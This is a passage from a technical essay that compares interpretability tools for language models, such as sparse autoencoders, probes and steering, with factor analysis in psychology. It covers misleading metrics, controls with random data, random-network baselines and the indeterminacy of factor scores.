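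A good correlation with a label doesn't rule out such side effects, because it shows only *when* a feature is active. What happens when someone activates it depends on the direction it adds to the representation and on what later layers do with that direction. Take the earlier case where *h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ and the directions *a*₁ and *a*₂ are 60 degrees apart. A probe that reads only the first concept has the direction *w* = *a*₁ − ½*a*₂. But adding *w* to the representation gives

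*h* + *w* = (*z*₁ + 1)*a*₁ + (*z*₂ − ½)*a*₂

The first concept rises by 1 and the second falls by ½, so a direction that detects a concept perfectly can still be a poor way to control it. An SAE can avoid this problem because it has separate directions for detecting a feature and for adding it back, but the added direction is trained to reconstruct representations, not to leave other concepts unchanged.

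Features that detect a concept may also differ from those that control it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported in 2025 that the two groups hardly overlap. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. These features produced larger changes, but with slightly lower selectivity.

They also activated pairs of features together. The effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an *R*² of at least 0.98 in every case. The side effects therefore don't come from interactions between features, unlike the effects of the pairs of directions that Hewitt built to produce an unrelated task. Auditors could measure each feature's side effects once and add them up. But the lack of interaction between two features doesn't establish that either of them controls only one concept.

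The experiment used simple sentences and two models much smaller than those that companies deploy. Setting a feature to five times its maximum takes the model far outside its normal range, so gentler steering might be more selective. The sparse shift autoencoders worked on the final layer and the others on the middle one, which makes the types hard to compare. The experiment can't establish how often features in a large model have side effects. But it does refute the general rule that a feature which identifies a concept well will also change only that concept, under conditions that should have favoured the rule.

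### Scores that can mislead

These conclusions depend partly on the metrics. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such metrics on representations they had built, so they knew which factors each representation contained and how it mixed them. Of the 62 papers they surveyed on recovering underlying factors, 25 used MCC, nine used *R*² and two used DCI.

MCC can be high even when a representation mixes the factors. Suppose two features are *z*₁ + ½*z*₂ and ½*z*₁ + *z*₂. If the factors are uncorrelated, each feature has a correlation of 0.89 with its main factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, that correlation rises to 0.99, although the features mix the factors just as much. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem because the concepts in their test sentences are uncorrelated.

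MCC can also be high for noise, since the best of many meaningless features will correlate with a label by chance. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, a random representation scored 0.83. They recommend caution whenever the number of features exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, but this rule seems too strict for large samples under their own formula. The formula gives a chance correlation of roughly √(2 log *m* / *n*) for *m* features and *n* samples, which is only about 0.18 for 4,096 features and 500 samples. Mueller and colleagues also reduce the problem by choosing features on one set of sentences and scoring them on another.

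Disentanglement has a different weakness in that it doesn't always penalise missing factors. Joshi and colleagues report that a representation can get a perfect score after losing nine of ten independent factors. In their proof, no feature helps to predict a lost factor, so the factor has no importance and drops out of the weighted average. The remaining feature predicts only one factor, which counts as perfect disentanglement.

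Their experiment doesn't fully agree with the proof. In it, disentanglement fell steadily as they removed factors, while MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because it scored only the factors that had a matching feature. The way researchers calculate importance may explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, make the importances for each concept add up to 1. Under that convention, a lone feature would get full importance for all ten factors, including the nine it can't predict, and its disentanglement would be 0. Two papers could thus report opposite scores for the same representation under the same name. (The version of MCC that Mueller and colleagues use averages over every concept, so it would also reveal the loss.)

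Extra features distort the scores, a problem that bears more directly on SAEs. When Joshi and colleagues mixed all the factors into every feature and increased the number of features from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the factors were as mixed as before. When they instead divided each factor among more and more features, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though the features together still determined every factor.

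SAEs have far more features than Mueller and colleagues had concepts, which could have inflated the SAEs' disentanglement scores. The original representations scored lower, but they also had fewer entries, so the comparison is uneven. If the SAE features were less disentangled than they appeared, the side effects of steering would be less surprising. The steering results are the strongest evidence in the study because they don't depend on these metrics.

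For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend *R*², the share of each factor's variance that a probe can predict from the whole representation. *R*² stayed near zero for random representations. But with a linear probe, rotating the representation doesn't change *R*², so it can't show whether a concept has its own axis. That claim has to rely on metrics that more easily give misleading scores.

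These scores also all require a list of true factors, and even a complete physical theory may allow several such lists. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor in a circuit, described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A representation that contains just temperature and current therefore loses no information, but none of the metrics they tested detects this when a missing quantity depends jointly on two others. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

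## Whether the methods also find named structure in random data

A method that recovers the dimensions of boxes might also report dimensions in data that have none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis marked parts of the salmon's brain as predictive of the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that look significant by chance.

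A named factor is weaker evidence of real structure the more often the same method would produce one from noise. Suppose a method returns a factor that people can name 95% of the time when a real factor exists, and 90% of the time when none does. If the probability of a real factor was 50% beforehand, getting a nameable one should raise it to only 51%. If the method produced nameable factors from noise 5% of the time, the probability would rise to 95%.

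### Nine factors from a table of random numbers

In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) analysed random numbers presented as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. They chose principal components by the same rule as Tom Swift and rotated them, which gave nine factors that explained 71% of the variance. They found the factors easy to name. "Social leadership" had high loadings for warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious, while "docility" combined patient and shallow with a negative loading for aggressive. They could also recall published studies that seemed to support the factors.

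The ratings were random numbers from a book of normal deviates. The researchers attached the trait names before the analysis and ran it only once, so they didn't search for a solution that made sense.

The nine components explain 71% of the variance partly because the sample is small. With unlimited random data, every eigenvalue would be 1, and nine components out of 20 would explain 45%. With 50 people, two unrelated ratings correlate beyond ±0.28 about 5% of the time. Twenty traits form 190 pairs, so nine or ten correlations of that size should appear by chance. The leading components capture these correlations and so explain more of the variance. The factors named "sincerity", "kindness" and "tactfulness" were also suspect, because each had only one loading above 0.5 and so represented little more than a single rating.

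Armstrong and Soelberg then surveyed 46 factor-analytic studies in six journals. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, and 21 reported neither reliability nor validity. Several had results no more impressive than those from the random numbers. They suggested splitting the sample and analysing each half separately, writing down the expected factors in advance, or running the same analysis on random data of the same size. Splitting the sample would have shown that the factors in their own example were spurious, because chance correlations in one half rarely recur in the other. Retraining an SAE with a new seed is a weaker check, because both runs use the same data and could find the same chance patterns.

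### Rotating noise towards a hypothesis

Writing down the expected factors beforehand gives less protection against chance findings if the analyst then rotates the solution towards them (target rotation). *On Subjectivity in Factor Analysis* (Horn, 1967) and *Capitalization on Chance in Rotation of Factors* (Humphreys, Ilgen, McGrath and Montanelli, 1969) study how far rotation can make random data fit a hypothesis.

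A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an analyst predicts the loadings of *p* tests on one factor and has extracted *m* factors from random data. An oblique axis can point anywhere in the *m*-dimensional space that those factors span. Because the data are random, this space has no special relation to the prediction, and on average it contains a share *m*/*p* of the prediction's squared length. The best axis therefore has loadings whose cosine similarity to the prediction is about

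√(*m*/*p*)

This is 0.67 for the nine factors and 20 traits of the employee example, whatever the analyst predicted, but only 0.32 for four factors and 40 tests. A prediction about many tests and few factors is therefore much harder to satisfy by chance.

Simple structure may be harder to find in random data. In *The Uniqueness and Significance of Simple Structure*, Cattell and Gorsuch compared two sets of random data with measurements from the ball problem, an exercise modelled on Thurstone's boxes. The ball data gave a more nearly unique set of axes and more loadings near zero. This supports Thurstone's belief that many zeros are unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence comes from only one structured example, which psychologists had designed to have clear factors.

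### Parallel analysis

Horn (1965), in *A Rationale and Test for the Number of Factors in Factor Analysis*, had already made random data a routine control. In his method, now called parallel analysis, the analyst generates random tables with as many people and tests as the real one, calculates the eigenvalues of each random table's correlation matrix, and averages the eigenvalues at each rank across the tables. The analyst keeps a factor from the real data only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random average at the same rank.

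The older rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 would make sense with unlimited data. In a finite sample, however, slides on Horn's paper from the Psychometric Society (2016) explain that about half of the eigenvalues of unrelated tests should exceed 1, since they must average exactly 1. Horn's example used 65 measures of ability and other behaviour from 297 adults:

| Rank of eigenvalue | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
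|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 12.29 | 4.86 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Random data | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.38 |

The older rule keeps 16 factors here, and would have kept 29 from the random numbers. Parallel analysis keeps nine. The ninth passes by only 0.01, and Horn generated one random table, so a different table could easily have excluded it. Later versions compare each real eigenvalue with a percentile of the eigenvalues from many random tables, or shuffle the real scores to make the random tables.

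Parallel analysis can also reject a real factor. In the four-test example, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 1.00, 0.36 and 0.36. The second largest eigenvalue of four unrelated tests is on average slightly above 1, so the method would probably keep only one factor, although one factor can't produce those correlations. If the analyst first removes each test's unique variance, the second eigenvalue becomes 0.64. The corresponding value for random data from a few hundred people is roughly zero, so the method keeps both factors.

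Neither version helps to choose among the three descriptions of the four tests, because all three have the same eigenvalues. Doing better than random data on this measure is evidence for a subspace of a certain size, but not for any particular axes within it.

### Random labels for probes

Researchers who train probes face a similar problem, because a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags were. The word "run", for example, got the same tag in every context. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

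A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. On a task about which word in a sentence depends on which, one probe scored slightly higher on the random labels than on the real ones.

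The control also changed which ELMo layer scored higher. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). High accuracy on the first layer may partly reflect how easily a probe can identify individual words there.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies words clearly makes any word-based labelling easier to learn, so the control partly measures the representation. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes and take a high value to mean that the representation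 encodes the property, although it shows only that the real labels are easier to read from the representation than random ones.

Newer controls target a more specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task directly when researchers copied them in. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. To control for this, one test shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Ordinary shuffling would also have broken the link between labels and position, so a probe that used only position would have passed that test.

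### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Because an SAE is trained without labels, researchers can't shuffle them as a control, but they can randomise the network the SAE describes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several untrained versions of each model. One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. Another kept the trained input and output embeddings and randomised everything else, and a third used the model's weights from before training.

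They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. They then gave the model passages with some words marked, and it used the description to predict whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, the random versions scored relatively badly, as earlier research on one-layer models had found.

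Inspecting individual features shows a difference that the average scores do not. One feature from a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An auditor who read only this description would conclude that an untrained network had a concept of authority, when the feature only detects the string "Stark".

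Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads across different tokens. In trained models, the spread is wider in later layers, and some features respond to many different words that fit one description. In the random models, features at every depth mostly respond to one or a few tokens. A good description score therefore means more when a feature responds to different words with a related meaning.

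### Structure that random weights pass on

These results don't make the features of trained models meaningless. Text already has structure, and a random network can preserve it. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse combinations *x* = *Dz* + *e*, where the columns of *D* are directions, *z* holds a few active scores and *e* is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *We*

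The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the scores *z* are the same. An SAE may be able to recover those scores from the random network's output, and each feature would then correspond to something real in the text.

Another of Heap and colleagues' controls supports this explanation. They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token fresh random noise as its embedding, and description scores fell close to chance. The scores therefore depend on each token having a consistent input, which it still has when the weights are random.

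Random networks may also create some sparsity, rather than only preserving what is already in the text. In an artificial experiment, Heap and colleagues passed structured inputs and unstructured Gaussian noise through a small untrained network. SAEs could describe the two sets of outputs almost equally sparsely. The researchers leave open how much of the sparsity in a full transformer comes from the text and how much from the network.

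The "Stark" feature thus accurately describes a random network's representation, which does contain the identity of the word, but it can't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the data the way rare words are. The chess case is probably the better guide for an auditor looking for deception or an intention to cause harm, since no single word reveals either.

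### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They had first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions. One common type, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance while recovering only three of those directions closely. (An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common, but 43% when their frequencies varied widely.)

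The dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, so the SAE could learn only when to activate them. In another, the encoder directions stayed fixed, so the SAE learned what each feature adds to the reconstruction and its activation threshold, but not the pattern of inputs it responds to. The first row below is for JumpReLU, an SAE that learns such thresholds, and the others are for BatchTopK.

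| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder directions | Random encoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature for a label | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The tie in the middle row is less damaging than it looks, because that test depends on when a feature is active, and the SAE with a random decoder could still learn this. The random encoder is the relevant control, and its score of 0.65 is still close to 0.70 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50. On feature descriptions, however, the random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

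Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison is closer, with description scores of 0.87 against 0.90 and editing scores of 0.73 against 0.72. It relies largely on a baseline whose decoder directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The directions can still learn considerably within this limit. If *r* is the starting direction and *f* is a useful direction perpendicular to it, then 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to *f*, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Calling this baseline random therefore overstates the case against SAEs.

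The result shows that a dictionary can score highly even when its directions are far from those an unrestricted SAE would choose. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. For an audit, the useful measure is how far a dictionary's score exceeds that of a restricted baseline like this, and the margin is small on several standard metrics.

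### What to keep fixed and what to randomise

A control is informative when it removes the thing a claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce the same result. Different claims therefore need different controls:

| Claim | Keep fixed | Randomise |
|---|---|---|
| The tests share more factors than chance would produce | Numbers of people and tests, each test's distribution, the analysis | Which scores belong to the same person |
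| A probe reads a part of speech, not just the word | Representations, words, frequency of each label | Which label each word gets |
| Training created a feature | Architecture, size of the weights, texts, SAE settings, naming procedure | The weights |
| The directions an SAE learned matter | Activations, dictionary size, number of active features | The directions |
| A concept has its own axis | The subspace and the information in it | The axes |

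Small mismatches can make a comparison with a random baseline unreliable. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a transformer trained on disease histories, includes random directions among its baselines. All the sparse baselines, including the random one, could fill the same summary cards used to present SAE features. But the SAE had 18.3 active features on average and the random directions had 14.0, so the larger number could account for part of any difference in quality.

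Such controls need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a real result that beats all of *B* random repetitions has a *p*-value of 1/(*B* + 1). Beating twenty repetitions is therefore enough to get below 0.05, and several of the controls don't require retraining the language model.

The last row of the table matters most for the uniqueness of named concepts, and few of the experiments above test it. A random rotation works as a control for neurons or ICA axes, as in the gene-editing test on microscope images, but not for an SAE retrained on the rotated data, because the SAE would learn the rotated directions. A better control for SAEs would replace the activations with Gaussian noise with the same correlations. This noise keeps the subspace but removes the heavy tails that could identify axes within it. If an SAE's directions were as stable on the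 noise as on the real activations, their stability would not be evidence that the model has preferred axes.

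## Whether fixed axes determine the score of each input

Most audits report scores, such as how strongly a prompt activated a concept, much as a school might report that a pupil's verbal ability is 1.41 standard deviations above average. In factor analysis, a person's score is not fully determined even when the axes are fixed and every loading is known exactly.

### More unknowns than equations

For one person, the model *x* = Λξ + ε gives *p* equations, one per test. The unknowns are *m* factor scores and *p* unique parts, so there are *m* more unknowns than equations. An analyst can raise the person's factor score a little, lower the unique parts to compensate, and get the same test results.

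The model also requires that, across the whole population, each factor has a variance of one and the unique parts are unrelated to the factors and to one another. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) gives a small example in which infinitely many sets of scores meet these requirements. Four tests load 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a single factor. The best estimate of the factor is a weighted sum of the test results, but this sum has a variance of only 0.74. To meet the requirements, the analyst must add a variable *u* that has a variance of 0.26 and is uncorrelated with all four tests.

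Any such variable will do. If *u* is normal, the ability is spread symmetrically. If *u* is highly skewed, a small group of people has exceptionally high ability and no similar group has exceptionally low ability. Both versions reproduce every test result. (Requiring normal factors would exclude the skewed version but leave infinitely many normal ones.)

The analyst can't leave *u* out, because Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the tests can equal the factor. A factor and four unrelated unique parts span five dimensions, but four tests span only four.

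Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, places this problem third, since the analyst must first determine the unique variances and then the rotation. He stresses that the rival scores exist even when the analyst knows the true correlations, so testing more people doesn't remove them.

### How far apart two versions can be

The mathematician Edwin Wilson raised the problem in a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*, where he pointed out that more than one variable could serve as general ability. According to Peeters, H. T. H. Piaggio divided general ability in the 1930s into a part that the tests determine and an arbitrary part, and showed that the arbitrary part shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows to infinity.

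Louis Guttman measured the size of the problem in *The Determinacy of Factor Score Matrices* (1955). Let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict. A valid version of the factor is then

ξ′ = ξ̂ + *u*

where the estimate ξ̂ has variance ρ² and *u* has variance 1 − ρ². Reversing the sign of *u* gives another valid version, ξ″ = ξ̂ − *u*. Because ξ̂ and *u* are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two versions is

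ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

No two valid versions can correlate less than this. For a single factor, ρ² = *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over all the tests. If every loading is 0.5, each test adds a third to *S*, and ρ² is *p*/(*p* + 3):

| Number of tests | Predictable share, ρ² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.930 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

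With four tests, two analysts could use the same loadings and fit the data perfectly, yet rank people in almost unrelated orders. The four verbal and number tests from the earlier example have higher loadings, so they determine people's scores more closely. Any two versions of their general factor must correlate at least 0.68, but two versions of the verbal-number contrast may correlate only 0.28. A school could therefore say more about a pupil's general level than about whether the pupil is stronger on verbal tests than on number tests.

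Psychologists more often report reliability, the share of a score's variance that isn't measurement error. For repeated measurements of one ability, ρ² is the reliability of the total score. If the reliability is 0.8, which many testers would accept, two versions of the factor can have a correlation as low as 0.6. Ward (1986) shows that for repeated measurements of this kind, Guttman's minimum is a lower-bound estimate of reliability.

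The arbitrary part also affects what the factor can mean. Since *u* can be any variable unrelated to the tests, it could be a rescaled list of random numbers. With four tests, the factor would then correlate √(1 − 0.571), or 0.65, with those numbers, or −0.65 if they were subtracted instead of added. If an analyst named the factor by looking at the loadings, the name would fit both versions equally well.

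### Ordinary uncertainty or no single factor

Psychologists largely forgot this discussion and then repeated it. *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's* (Steiger, 1979) describes the parallels. Peter Schönemann restarted the debate in 1971 by studying the average of Guttman's minimum over all the common and unique factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, *p* tests with *m* common factors predict on average *p*/(*p* + *m*) of the variance of the *p* + *m* common and unique factors, so the average minimum is (*p* − *m*)/(*p* + *m*). This average depends only on the numbers of tests and common factors, so higher loadings do not raise it.

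McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, replied that a factor is uniquely defined, although its numerical values are indeterminate. If only one factor exists, the relevant measure is the correlation ρ between the estimate and that factor, not the correlation between two imaginary versions of it. For four tests with loadings of 0.5, ρ is 0.76, and McDonald did not find such figures disturbing. Guttman's 0.14 is also an extreme case, because two versions with unrelated arbitrary parts would correlate 0.57.

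In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew gave this position a Bayesian form by treating a person's factor score as a random quantity whose distribution changes once the test results are known. The score has mean 0 and variance 1 before testing, and mean ξ̂ and variance 1 − ρ² afterwards. On this view, indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty and should be reported as such. For example, a pupil with an estimate of 1 on the four tests would get an interval from about −0.3 to 2.3.

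Michael Maraun rejected this in 1996. He argued that a variable is a common factor if and only if it satisfies the model's equations, and that infinitely many variables do. In his view, anyone who speaks of *the* factor, and of uncertainty about its value, assumes a hidden cause that isn't in the equations. One reply was that the same reasoning would rule out almost all psychological measurement.

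Suppose four noisy thermometers measure the temperature of many rooms. Their readings could satisfy the same equations as scores on four ability tests, but nobody would conclude that each room has infinitely many temperatures, because we can define temperature without those thermometers. Bartholomew's interval makes sense when the quantity being measured has such an independent definition. If an ability is defined only by its loadings on four tests, Maraun's objection is much harder to answer, because it is unclear what the interval is supposed to contain.

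*Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) treats indeterminacy as a form of measurement uncertainty, which in the physical sciences should be reported with every measurement. This form threatens validity because it makes the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to measure less clear. Psychologists rarely report indeterminacy in any form. Johnson blames this partly on statistical software, which makes ignoring it routine.

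### Why more variables help

Peeters agrees that analysts should report the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. He distinguishes three forms of indeterminacy: the estimate differs from the factor, it has the wrong distribution, and infinitely many other variables satisfy the model equally well. As an example of the wrong distribution, the estimated scores with four tests have a variance of 0.57 instead of 1, which makes people look more alike than the model assumes.

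All three forms depend on the same table,

(Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹

whose diagonal contains 1 − ρ² for each factor. Every test that loads on a factor adds information to ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ, and the inverse shrinks as this information accumulates. Peeters proves that the table shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows to infinity. The number of factors must stay finite, each factor must affect a fixed fraction of the tests, and the non-zero loadings, weighted by the unique variances, must not fade towards zero. The rival versions then converge on the estimate, even if the data aren't normal.

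Adding tests raises determinacy much more slowly when loadings are weak. With loadings of 0.1, the minimum correlation between alternative sets of factor scores is only 0.60 even with 400 tests. A penalty that forces loadings to zero also reduces determinacy, because fewer tests carry information about each factor. Peeters therefore prefers to estimate all the loadings and then rotate them towards simple structure.

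Steiger had attacked an earlier version of this defence, in which psychologists imagined an infinite supply of further tests measuring the same factors. He considered it circular because nobody can define that supply without assuming the factors. He also pointed out that an analyst has only the tests in hand, and the formula still gives their indeterminacy. Peeters's theorem is most useful where thousands of relevant measurements already exist, as in imaging. Peeters concedes that the model may not suit traditional surveys.

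He also connects the problem to variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data from a few unobserved variables. For each input, such a network produces a probability distribution (the posterior) over the values of those variables. In posterior collapse, a variable's distribution equals the one the designers assumed at the start, whatever the input, so the variable carries no information about the input. The same happens in the factor model when ρ² falls to zero. Bartholomew's distribution then always has mean zero and variance one.

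Researchers usually blame posterior collapse on the training objective, poor optimisation or an overly flexible network. Peeters's derivation shows that none of these is necessary, because the factor model can collapse even though its posterior is exact. Training could still be at fault in some cases. When a variable strongly affects thousands of pixels, his theorem implies that its value should be nearly determinate, so a collapse there would need another explanation.

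Peeters expects the problem to worsen in models with several layers of unobserved variables, since each layer usually has fewer variables from which to infer the next. Carroll's higher-order general ability is a small case of this, inferred from two abilities in the earlier example. Even if psychologists knew both abilities exactly, two versions of the general factor could have a correlation as low as 0.33. If they had only the four test results, the correlation could be as low as 0.12. A second factor analysis can therefore recover a general factor but leave people's scores on it almost undetermined.

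### Scores inside a network

Part of this difficulty doesn't arise in neural networks, because researchers can read every activation. Anyone who runs the same probe or SAE encoder on the same input gets the same score. Steiger uses the term "components" for weighted sums of the observed variables, and notes that they have few of the indeterminacy problems of factors because they are calculated from the data.

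Whether fixed axes determine the score is again in question when an auditor reads the number as an estimate of something else, such as how strongly the model represented a concept. Peng and colleagues posit such underlying scores in their equation *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*), which, unlike the factor model, has no unique parts. If *A* had no more directions than the representation has entries, and the directions were independent, the equation could be solved for *z*. Factor scores can be determinate in a similar way. Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill (1998), in *Conditions for Factor (In)determinacy in Factor Analysis*, give the conditions under which a finite number of tests is enough. In the simplest case, a test depends on one factor and has no unique part, so dividing the test result by the loading gives the factor score.

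An SAE with 131,072 directions for a representation with 4,096 entries leaves at least 126,976 independent ways to change the scores without changing the representation. If the scores were uncorrelated, a linear estimate would recover on average only 4,096/131,072 of a feature's variance, about 3%. By Guttman's formula, two equally valid versions of an average feature could then have a correlation of −0.94, which makes them almost exact opposites. Peeters's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables.

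Rival scores also have different consequences in a language model than in ability testing. A person's ability may affect behaviour that the tests didn't cover, so the part of the ability score that the tests don't determine can still matter. In a language model, the next-word prediction depends on the text only through the representations at a given layer, so two sets of scores that add up to the same representations can't lead to different predictions. They can still lead to different audit reports, and to different results when an auditor removes one of the features.

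### When a sparse code is unique

Sparsity can remove the remaining freedom. Peng and colleagues use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Out of a possible hundred thousand or more features, one should be able to read six from its representation: tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, a championship match, England and a decisive victory. Sparsity makes this reading unique only if no other small set of features could produce the same representation.

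It can't if no non-zero combination of up to 2*K* directions vanishes, where *K* is the largest number of active features allowed. That is the distinctness condition of the atomic-feature theory, and it makes the sparse code unique. Conversely, if such a combination does vanish, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for one representation. (Whether the dictionary itself is unique is a separate question, which also depends on how varied the inputs are.)

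A second SAE split the Einstein feature into scientists, Germany and famous people. If the split were exact and one dictionary contained all four directions, the Einstein direction, suitably scaled, would equal the sum of the other three. If scores can be negative, they already stop being unique at *K* = 2, because Einstein minus scientists equals Germany plus famous people. Ordinary SAEs allow only positive scores, so uniqueness first fails at *K* = 3. A text about Max Planck, another famous German scientist, could then have the same representation as one about Einstein. Choosing the code with the fewest features would give "Einstein" for both. An auditor who deleted the Germany feature would change the representation under the three-feature code but not under the Einstein code.

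The condition can hold only if 2*K* is no larger than the number of entries, since any set of directions larger than that is linearly dependent. With 4,096 entries and 64 active features, 2*K* is only 128, and directions drawn at random would satisfy the condition with probability one. Trained directions aren't random, however, and there are too many sets of 128 to check. A quicker test is to compare directions in pairs. The condition holds whenever the cosine between every two directions, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2*K* − 1), which is about 0.008 for 64 active features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even a random dictionary would fail this test while meeting the condition.

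Real dictionaries also reconstruct representations imperfectly, so a combination that nearly vanishes can do almost as much harm as one that vanishes exactly. The constant γ in the distinctness condition, ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖, limits this harm. If two codes, *z* and *z*′, each miss the representation by at most δ, their scores can differ by at most

‖*z* − *z*′‖ ≤ 2δ/γ

For the most constrained SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a typical δ is about 0.38 for representations of length one. Since γ can't exceed 1, the bound is at least 0.77, and it rises to 1.54 if γ is 0.5. These are upper limits, and the actual differences may be much smaller. An auditor could measure them by running several encoders on one fixed dictionary and comparing their scores for each input.

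## What lies in the unnamed residual

The unnamed residual is the part of a representation that the named concepts don't explain. It can matter even when it is small, which is when an auditor may be most tempted to treat it as noise. Psychologists face the same temptation with ε, the part of a test result that the factors don't explain, and the way they divide it up shows why a small residual can matter.

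### Specific variance and error

Psychologists divide a test's variance into three parts. Common variance comes from the factors the test shares with others. Specific variance comes from stable differences between people that only this test detects, and error is whatever changes when the same people take the test again. The factor model combines specific variance and error in ε because neither contributes to the correlations between tests.

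In the four-test example, each test has a common variance of 0.64 and a unique variance of 0.36. Suppose one of them is a vocabulary test, and people's results correlate 0.90 with their results a week later. Error then accounts for 0.10, and the other 0.26 is specific to the test, perhaps reflecting knowledge of rare words. About 70% of the unique variance thus comes from real differences between people, which nobody could detect from the correlations among the four tests. What counts as specific also depends on the other tests. If the psychologist adds a second vocabulary test, knowledge of rare words becomes common variance and can appear as a new factor.

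In a neural network, the residual is a fixed function of the input, apart from rounding, so it contains no random error. Some of it may be unimportant if later layers do not use it, and some may come from the auditor's method. For instance, the ‖*f*‖₁ penalty lowers an SAE's activation estimates even for features it has found correctly, and the shortfall becomes part of the residual.

### How a list of concepts falls short

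The simplest gap is a missing concept. If nobody has labelled sarcasm, a model's representation of sarcasm stays in the residual, except for any part that overlaps with named directions.

A feature labelled with a concept can also fail to respond to some instances of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words starting with S, but not to "short". A separate feature for the word "short" represented its first letter instead, a failure known as absorption. When researchers removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped by more than 6 points on its internal scale. Removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. An auditor watching the "starts with S" feature would have concluded that the model had no information about the first letter of "short".

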